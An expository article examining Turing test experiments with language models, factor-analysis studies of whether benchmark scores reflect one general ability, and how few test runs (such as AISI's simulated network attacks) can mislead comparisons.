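Experimenters who played Turing's three-player game with language models have reached opposite results. In one series, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. In another, 36 of 37 judges correctly identified an older OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, as the machine. These results are compatible because the two teams tested different models under different conditions. But it is hard to say which conditions mattered, or whether even GPT-4.5 showed more than an ability to seem human in a short chat.

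### Contests before language models

The Loebner Prize was the best-known public version of the test from 1991 to 2019. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that its games lasted 5 to 25 minutes and that the best program each year won a bronze medal. No program won the silver, which required fooling half the judges in a three-player game, or the gold, which also required a robot body. Critics complained that the contest encouraged scripted tricks and used untrained judges who decided too quickly.

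In 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled about a third of its judges, and the organisers had mistaken Turing's 30% forecast for a pass mark. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. Later experimenters also gave language models characters to play, with much greater success.

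### GPT-4.5 and the persona

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen described their experiments in a 2025 preprint and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Their participants, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers, played 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program on a split screen for five minutes, then said which was the person. The program's *win rate* is the share of games in which the judge chose it as the person, so random guessing would give a win rate of about 50%.

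Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model little except that it was taking part in a Turing test. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, they included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s.

| System | Prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
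| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

A win rate of 73% shows that judges could distinguish GPT-4.5 from a person. If they had seen no difference, they would have been right half the time. They were right only 27% of the time, so they must have noticed real differences and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. If judges expect people to write casually, they will tend to pick the more casual contestant, which can be the machine. A win rate above 50% therefore doesn't show that the experimenters made a mistake, although *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) argues that it does and that a machine should never beat 50%.

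UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* calls Llama, which won 56% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the people in the same games. However, that figure combines a win rate of 45% with students and 65% with online workers, who chose Llama nearly twice as often as they chose the real person. An average near 50% can hide one group of judges' consistent preference for one contestant.

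### What the judges were looking for

Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to choose as human a contestant who made small typing errors, didn't know something, or answered directly without sounding formal. A well-informed system that writes carefully therefore has to hide these strengths to win. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and says the winning traits weren't the mathematical and logical intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

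The results for the weaker systems support him. ELIZA won slightly more often than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can write a working program or summarise a contract and ELIZA can only rearrange what someone has typed. A test of general ability should rank GPT-4o far above ELIZA.

ELIZA's 23% win rate also shows how often judges failed to spot a program that should have been easy to recognise. If judges guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise ELIZA, they were guessing in 46% of games. A few judges may have been careless, and some of the people they were talking to may have given dull or strange answers. Either way, fooling these judges is a fairly easy test for a machine to pass.

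The persona also makes it harder to infer general ability from the 73%. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a slangy introvert doubled its win rate, but presumably didn't make it better at following a proof or planning a project. Bergen says that the models "have the ability to appear human-like" but may be worse at working out what that takes. The researchers worked that out for them when they wrote the persona.

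A defender of the Turing test can reply that actors need directions too, and that playing a character consistently while a stranger asks questions takes real ability. This is partly right, since GPT-4.5 did considerably better than Llama with the same persona. The difference could reflect a better understanding of people or a better command of slang. If capability is judged by a system's best result, GPT-4.5 can pass as human in a five-minute chat, because anyone can copy the prompt, but this is a narrower claim than the one the test's defenders make.

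What the games could reveal depended on the judges' questions as well as the length of the conversations. Rahimov and colleagues report a median of about eight messages per conversation, roughly four from each side. Turing's imaginary examiner also makes only four remarks in getting from a summer's day to Mr Pickwick, but they test the poet quite thoroughly. Four questions about someone's weekend reveal much less. As with Shieber's bound, extra games wouldn't have helped if the judges had stayed with small talk.

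### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute games to see whether extra time would help. They recruited 205 new online workers, who played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experimenters used GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%. ELIZA won 17%.

Temtsin and colleagues point out that the best model's margin over 50% was smaller in the 15-minute games than in the five-minute ones. But the best model had also changed, so the drop from 73% to 59% may have nothing to do with the extra time. Llama gives a cleaner comparison because it played at both lengths. Its overall figure was 56% each time, but the five-minute judges included students, while the 15-minute judges were all online workers. Among online workers, Llama fell from 65% to 56%. If each figure came from about a hundred games,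 chance could easily produce that gap.

The extra ten minutes may therefore have helped judges somewhat. They were still far from identifying these models reliably, though they may have spent the added time on more small talk.

### The experiment with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. Judges in their experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand could talk for as long as they liked. The team also ran Turing's man-imitates-woman game to find the error rate that the machine had to match. They excluded ten games because of server problems and misunderstandings about roles, which left 37 of each kind.

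The man fooled the judge in 21 of his 37 games, or 57%. GPT-4-Turbo fooled the judge in one of 37, or 3%, so it clearly failed by Turing's standard. Based on the confidence intervals, the man's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 72%, but the machine's is unlikely to exceed 12%.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is "premature" to claim that an AI system has passed the Turing test. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that GPT-4-Turbo failed with the prompt they gave it. That failure can't refute a different model's success, and their study differs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments in at least ten ways.

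| | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.5, Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o, ELIZA | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character | Introverted, slangy, familiar with internet culture | Student at the same university, writing formally in one or two sentences |
| Time | Five minutes for both conversations | No limit; about 14 minutes on average |
| Games per person | Eight, in either role | One, in one role |
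| Preparation | Instructions for both roles together | Practice chat, rehearsed decision and a question to check that players knew their role |
| Place | Online | Supervised rooms on campus |
| Screens | Both chats side by side on one screen | A separate laptop for each chat |
| Judges | Students and paid online workers | Students and staff, excluding computer science and philosophy |
| Games with the best-scoring model | 254 | 37 |
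| Standard for success | 50% | The man-imitates-woman game |

The model and its prompt may explain most of the gap. In Jones and Bergen's study, the closest match to GPT-4-Turbo is GPT-4o without a persona, which won only 21% of its five-minute games. That is 52 points below GPT-4.5 with a persona. Differences in time, place, judges and everything else would account for the remaining 18 points.

The instructions to GPT-4-Turbo may also have hurt its performance. Temtsin and colleagues told it to use formal language, which Jones and Bergen's judges took as a sign of a machine. They also told it to make frequent grammatical errors, which was probably better advice, and to pause before answering, which a language model can't do unless the surrounding software adds the delay. It also had to pose as a Canterbury student to judges who knew the campus. The San Diego students did slightly better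 as judges than the online workers, possibly because they could ask one another about shared places and experiences.

Models related to GPT-4-Turbo have done much better in an easier format. In Jones and Bergen's earlier two-player games, judges talked to one contestant at a time and had no person to compare it with. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of 100 games, and GPT-4o in 76% of 63 games. The prompt told the models to act young, a bit sassy, not very knowledgeable and bad at mathematics, a persona similar to Eugene Goostman's, though the models were more fluent.

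Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but they can't test this with their data. They found no significant relation between a game's length and the judge's accuracy, but judges were wrong about the machine only once, so there was almost no chance of detecting one. Judges also chose when to stop, and a judge who is already sure will stop early. Only four games finished within five minutes, and the judge was right in all four. An experimenter would have to assign game lengths at random to measure their effect on accuracy.

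### One model, two versions of the test

Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, in a simple and an enhanced version of the Turing test. The model is tiny by current standards, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as Llama-3.1-405B. In the simple version, an online worker chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether the partner was human. In the enhanced version, the judge compared the model with a real person for five minutes. Players in that version also had to pass a quiz on the rules, and both the judge and the person earned a bonus if the judge was right.

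| Prompt | Correct in the simple version | Correct in the enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

With a persona, this small model passed as human in 56% of the simple games. A much larger related model had the same pass rate in Jones and Bergen's three-player version. Because the three-player test was harder, the equal percentages do not show that the models were equally convincing.

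In the simple version, the partner was always a machine, so a judge who suspected everyone would have scored 100%. Turing had asked for a safeguard against this in 1952. The enhanced version added a side-by-side comparison, but it also changed the number of chats, the time, the pay and the screening, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Rahimov and colleagues credit the comparison in particular, which is plausible, but they would have to vary it alone to show this.

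They also suggest that judges catch machines more often with unusual questions than with ordinary ones. In the enhanced games with a persona, judges were right 73% of the time when they talked about the weather and 83% of the time when they talked about less common topics, such as humour or logic. But the second figure comes from about six conversations, so one more wrong judgement would have lowered it to 67%.

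### A pass rule that favours small experiments

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%. Under this rule, a machine can pass because the experimenter collected too little evidence to fail it. That is a serious flaw in a general rule, but it hardly matters in their own study, because GPT-4.5 won far more than half of its many games.

Suppose an experiment has ten games and uses the usual 5% significance level. If judges were guessing, a machine would win at most one game about 1.1% of the time, and at most two games about 5.5% of the time. So one win counts as significantly below 50%, but two wins don't, and the machine fails only if it wins no more than one game. Now take a machine with a true win rate of 30%, which judges correctly identify in seven games out of ten. Its chance of winning at most one game is

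0.7<sup>10</sup> + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.15.

The machine therefore passes about 85% of the time, but it would pass less than 1% of the time in a test of a hundred games. This gives a developer who wants to announce a pass a reason to play as few games as reviewers will accept.

Temtsin and colleagues describe a study of that size, in which judges spent seven minutes on each of ten games with ChatGPT-4 and were right in nine. ChatGPT-4 would have passed under this rule if the judges had been wrong in one more game. The study's author concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing, but that figure is actually the chance that a judge who guesses will be right in exactly nine games out of ten.

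An *equivalence test* fixes the rule by reversing the burden of proof. The experimenter decides in advance what difference from 50% is small enough to ignore, say up to ten percentage points. The experimenter then assumes that the machine's true win rate is below 40% or above 60%, and the machine passes only if the results are strong enough to reject both possibilities. To check this, the experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the win rate and sees whether all of it falls between 40% and 60%.

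With ten games, no result can pass, because the interval is always too wide. If judges can't tell a machine from a person, the machine needs about 215 games to have an 80% chance of passing. A small experiment now makes it harder for a developer to claim success.

GPT-4.5 would fail this test. Its 73% over 254 games has a 90% interval of about 68% to 78%, well above the range. This correctly shows that judges could distinguish it from a person, but failing may be the wrong result if the question is whether it could fool them. An experimenter who cares only about whether a machine can fool judges can drop the upper limit and require the whole interval to lie above 40%. GPT-4.5 would then pass easily. To pass this version in ten games, a machine would need at least eight wins. A machine with a true win rate of 30% would manage that less than 0.2% of the time.

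The ten-point margin is still a choice. Experimenters could also use an equivalence test to compare the machine with the man in Turing's original game, but they would need more games because both rates are uncertain. Showing that two rates near 50% differ by less than ten points, with the same 80% chance of success, takes about 430 games of each kind, and Temtsin and colleagues played 37.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

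In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor each staked $10,000 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. The money will go to a charity the winner chooses. Their rules require much longer conversations than any of the experiments above. In each trial, each of three judges interviews one machine and three people in writing, for two hours each.

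At least two of the three judges must say that the machine is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The long interviews give judges time to ask for much more than small talk, so a pass would be considerably stronger evidence than a win in five minutes. But three judges are very few. If they couldn't distinguish a perfect imitator from the humans and ranked it at random, counting the possible rankings shows that it would meet the ranking condition in only 9 trials out of 16, or about 56%. It would fail the rest through bad luck, even before the judges decided whether to call it human.

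As with the Metaculus questions, a single official pass would settle the bet, and Kapor could win because nobody entered a suitable machine. These terms are reasonable for a bet, which has to end with a winner, but a researcher who wanted to know how dependably a machine could pass would keep running the test.

### Retiring the test or making it harder

Articles in *Nature* and *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 asked whether to give up the test. In 2026, a policy article in *Science* called more broadly for moving beyond comparisons with people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises the *Science* article's complaint that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debates about artificial general intelligence, even though researchers largely stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago.

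The evidence from judges supports the critics. The test rewards typing errors and ignorance, which makes it a strange way to measure ability, and a developer who trained a model to pass it would be training the model to make mistakes and lie about what it is.

Rahimov and colleagues reply that experimenters should improve the test with longer conversations, judges experienced at detecting language models, and rewards for asking hard questions. They would also let judges set real tasks, such as building a website or composing a presentation. A person with specialist skills could compete against the machine, and both could use the internet and other AI systems.

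Longer games and better judges would make a pass more impressive. Other parts of the proposal are less convincing. If the human contestant can consult an AI system, the judge may end up comparing one machine's answers with another's. If the judge asks both contestants for a website, an evaluator could just check whether the machine's site works. Asking which site a human built rewards the machine for doing the job worse, since delivering a flawless site in forty seconds would identify it as the machine. Expert judges would probably notice this soonest, so a harder test could produce more false fails as well as fewer false passes.

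Temtsin and colleagues also want to keep the test, with the man-imitates-woman game as the standard and about 44 minutes per game. They argue this partly because people can use the test to learn when a chatbot has become good enough to deceive them. This is the strongest argument for keeping it. Scammers choose their own persona and mostly write to people with no training in spotting machines. Jones and Bergen's use of casual judges and short chats weakens their experiment as a test of general ability, but makes it a fairly realistic test of deception. It may underestimate the danger, because the judges knew that one of the two contestants was a machine.

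### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Nobody has yet varied the model, the time limit and the type of judge independently in one experiment. Researchers could choose two language models of very different ability, as measured by hard tasks outside the game, and give both the same well-tested persona. They would then randomly assign games to a five-minute limit or no limit, and to ordinary or trained judges. Judges would earn a bonus for being right, and each judge and human contestant would play only once. With 215 games for each of the eight combinations, the experiment would need 1,720 games, less than twice the number in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments.

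If the weaker model did as well as the stronger one against trained judges with unlimited time, the win rate would measure how well a model plays a character. If the stronger model stayed close to 50% while the weaker one's win rate fell sharply, a pass under those conditions would be evidence of more than charm, and it would be the best result so far for Turing's defenders. If the judges identified both as machines, the earlier passes would appear to be a product of short chats and casual judges.

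The researchers would also need to read the transcripts. A trained judge might catch the stronger model because it couldn't follow an argument, or because it used a favourite phrase too often, and only the first would be evidence about its general ability.

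## Do test scores reflect one general ability or many?

A buyer who needs an AI system for work that no test covers must predict its performance from its scores on other tasks. A battery's total score helps only if systems that are stronger in one of the tested abilities tend to be stronger in the others. Suppose the buyer knows each system's average on nine tests and wants to predict its score on a tenth. If every pair of the ten tests has a correlation of 0.7, the average accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between systems on the tenth test. If the correlation is 0.2, the average accounts for about 14%, and if it is zero, the average accounts for none.

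Studies of language models mostly find these correlations high, but researchers disagree about why. Models may share something like general intelligence, or larger and newer models may just be better at everything their developers worked on.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explains the pattern. *Factor analysis* is a method for finding a small number of hidden dimensions, called factors, that would produce the correlations among a set of tests. The table shows invented correlations for four tests taken by many models.

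| | Logic | Algebra | Reading | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Algebra | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Reading | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| History | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

One factor can reproduce this table. Each test has a *loading*, which here is its correlation with the factor. The loadings are 0.9 for logic, 0.8 for algebra, 0.7 for reading and 0.6 for history. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them, so the correlation between logic and algebra is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance the factor accounts for, which is 81% for logic and 36% for history. The four squares average 57.5%, so a researcher would report that this general factor "explains" 57.5% of the variance.

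Now suppose that logic and algebra correlate at 0.7, as do reading and history, but every pairing across the two groups correlates at only 0.1. Four loadings on a single factor cannot produce that pattern, so explaining it requires at least two factors. A model's logic score would then be nearly useless for predicting its history score.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every test taker has taken every test. AI developers rarely run all the available benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. *Item response theory* gets round this by placing test takers and questions on the same scale. In its common form, a test taker with ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

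*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates test takers just below that difficulty from those just above it. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One unit higher, it is 73% if *a* is 1 and 95% if *a* is 3. Another version adds a minimum for guessing, which turns 73% into 80% on a question with four options.

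The research organisation Epoch AI uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question, with the percentage score in place of the probability:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)</sup>).

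Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is the steepness of its curve. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that most closely reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare models A and C even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as each shares one with model B.

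The units are arbitrary because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old set of common-sense puzzles, to zero. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on that scale, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The public index uses different units, but Epoch AI converts it back into expected benchmark scores with the same kind of curve.

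Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that each model has only one capability, so the ranking it produces can't show that there is only one. They say this is "of course not the case" and that they chose the assumption for simplicity. The formula's close fit to the scores is better evidence. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though these are the same scores they used to fit it. Some misses follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a benchmark of software bugs and lower than predicted on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

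Ho and colleagues also compared capability with a separate measure from the testing organisation METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The combined score therefore predicts task length better than a typical single benchmark does. But recent models do better on both measures, as one would expect whether or not they have a single general ability.

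### What the factor studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported the earliest factor analysis of language models, covering 29 models and 27 tasks. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. The sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. The factors were also positively correlated with one another, from 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general ability could still underlie all three.

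*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a much stronger general factor. The study analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. Part of the difference may arise because none of the 12 tests covered spatial ability and because many of them were long, which reduces random error.

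Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities, based on the same theory of human intelligence as the ten-domain battery. They found only one smaller factor besides the general one, and it combined reading with knowledge. Some correlations also fit human categories badly. Two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35, while questions on law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.85 with a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue. The mathematics sets were short, so chance affected them more, but correcting for this raises their correlation only to about 0.44.

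Even when there is a strong general factor, predictions of a model's score on a single test can be far off. The standard deviation of scores averaged about 20 percentage points across the 12 tests. Someone who knew a model's exact position on the general factor would still typically misjudge its score on one test by about 12 points.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham analysed the data behind the index with *principal component analysis*, a related method that looks for the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark he lists a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working with software tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring were all Claude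 models. Burnham had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are.

Later analyses also found one main dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Among 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs in the same category and 0.68 between pairs in different categories, so a benchmark's subject makes only a small difference to how models rank.

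### Why bigger and newer models score higher on everything

If children aged 4 to 16 took a spelling test and entered a long-jump contest, their results would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds, the best spellers might jump no farther than the others. A factor analysis of all the children's results would show a strong general factor, which would mostly reflect age.

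Size could play the same role for language models, as Sühr and colleagues suggested computing power could. If two tests each correlate with size at 0.8 and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Release dates can have a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

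Real correlations with model size are weaker than in that example. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, so parameter count accounts for about 29% of the variation in that factor. But parameter count is a poor measure of everything a developer puts into a model. Two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of data, and one developer may have spent much more on improving the trained model.

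Factor analysis also depends on differences between models. The ADeLe Team, which favours a different method of evaluation, points out that it therefore won't find an ability that all models have or all lack. If every model in a sample scored zero for storing memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did in the ten-domain battery, no memory factor would appear, however important memory was for real work. The team goes too far, though, in calling it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities when their performance is so uneven. A factor that explains two-thirds of the variance leaves a third for unevenness.

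Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. He takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding with software tools didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

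In the 2023 factor study, Burnell and colleagues also found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50) than models without it. The study included only 29 models, which differed in many other ways, so it can't establish that the training caused either difference. But if training can improve one ability while harming another, developers can't be adjusting only a single general ability.

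### Separating size from ability

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 types of multiple-choice puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects, and came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested openly available models until March 2025. The average correlation between puzzle types was 0.64. Kearns then estimated how well a model of each size should do and correlated how far the models scored above or below those estimates, much like comparing children of the same age. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation but not most of it.

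Kearns went on to compare three statistical models. An ordinary factor model explains scores by hidden abilities and error, and ignores size. *Observational scaling laws*, which other researchers introduced in 2024, use principal components as measures of capability and relate them to size afterwards. They make no separate allowance for the quirks of individual tests, so a confusing instruction in one test can distort the estimate of a model's capability. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* allows for both size and error. With one ability it would be

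ability = *w* × log(size) + remainder,

score = loading × ability + error,

where *w* is the strength of the link between size and ability. The full version has five abilities, and it first transforms the scores by reversing an item response curve.

The ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size, and that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study probably was too.

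Kearns's own results don't support so strong a conclusion. A version that used the transformed scores but had no information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for size seems to have contributed little. All three factors in the structured model still rose with size, and the model allows them to correlate. A general factor could lie above them, as it does in the main theory of human intelligence.

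Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one type of puzzle at a time. Each method estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 types, learned from the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld type, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone. The gap between the first two could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64), and one type of puzzle accounts for about 70% of it. Both methods did much better than size alone, so a model's other scores contain useful information that its parameter count doesn't. But all 19 types came from the same multiple-choice benchmark, so the test can't show whether those scores would help predict results on a different kind of task.

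### Rating the tasks instead of comparing the models

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) start by defining 18 scales for what a question requires, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

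The researchers gave the questions to 15 models and recorded how each model's success rate fell as each demand rose, which gave every model a profile of 18 ability levels. One small reasoning model had levels of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, needs only levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model got 90.5% of the set right. It got 13.3% on an Olympiad-style set with many demands of 4 or 5. It scored 59.1% on a set of graduate science questions, below its 61.8% on another set that required harder reasoning. Reasoning demands alone wouldn't explain this, but the science questions also required specialist knowledge.

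Written descriptions fix the levels in a model's profile, so the profile doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. A model's value on the Epoch index depends partly on the rest of the collection, which keeps changing. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 13 new benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index.

Zhou and colleagues also trained programs to predict from the demand levels whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. According to the ADeLe Team, to which Zhou and colleagues belong, scores for the 15 models averaged 0.80 on tasks left out of the training, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The average on familiar tasks was 0.82, only slightly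 higher. A high score means that the program ranks questions well, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed on 90% of the questions to which the program gives a 90% chance. A firm deciding whether to trust unchecked work would also need to know whether the probabilities are accurate in this way.

Differences in model size can't explain these results, because each figure compares questions given to the same model. But the results don't show that models have 18 separate abilities, because questions can be difficult in 18 ways even if one model is better than another at all of them. Zhou and colleagues report that smaller sets of scales predicted less well, which is a reason to rate tasks in detail. The ADeLe Team adds that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers check which ones help with prediction, so there is no particular reason to think these 18 are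 the real divisions of ability.

The profiles give better evidence for separate abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved most in models that work through a problem at length before answering. Different ways of improving a model therefore seem to raise different abilities. The questions were all text, and the "unfamiliar" tasks came from existing benchmarks. The models are also now old, with GPT-4o and o1 among the newest, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the method in early 2025.

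### Predicting scores on new kinds of task

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. Outsiders can't easily tell what would be unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. He also suspects that new benchmarks get more attention when the best models fail them, which would make the well-known ones an unrepresentative sample.

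Researchers could avoid much of this problem by inventing tasks, such as learning a card game with new rules or finding the fault in a fictional machine, and publishing their predictions before any model attempts the tasks. The most useful comparisons would be between models with the same index value but different profiles, such as one stronger in coding and another stronger in mathematics. For each pair, the index would predict a tie and the profiles a winner. If the profile-based predictions were correct in 28 of 40 independent comparisons, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because coin tosses would do that well less than 1% of the time. A result near 20 would suggest that the profiles add little to the index when the tasks are new.

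Among models with different index values, the index would also have to predict better than release date and training effort alone. Otherwise, a buyer could ignore the battery and choose the newest large model.

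## How far a single run can mislead

A buyer who compares two systems by their scores assumes that each score would be about the same if someone ran the test again. At least four things can change a score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a system may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The test contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written. The environment can vary, for instance when a website loads slowly or a different AI model plays the customer. And the grader can make mistakes. Running the same test again helps a lot with the first problem and much less with the other three.

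### Ten attempts on one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

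If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a single attempt will miss that ability 70% of the time. Three attempts will all fail 34% of the time, and a tester would need nine to bring that risk below 5%.

The *standard error* of a success rate is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For *n* independent attempts with success rate *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a system succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or 14.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% interval of 2% to 58%. This approximation works poorly with so few attempts, and an exact calculation gives about 7% to 65%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

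If the true success rate were at the bottom of that interval, ten attempts would all fail about half the time. A model that never finishes in ten attempts may therefore be as able as one that finishes three times. Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up, also had ten attempts and finished none. If both models had the same success rate, a split at least this uneven would occur 21% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. Counting steps distinguishes an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that stalled at the start, whereas a pass mark treats both as failures.

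In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier version's rate. The 95% interval for 6 of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, and Fisher's test comparing the two versions gives a p-value of 0.37. AISI would have needed roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The six successes alone therefore don't establish that the newer version was better. It probably was, since in 3 of 10 attempts it also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished.

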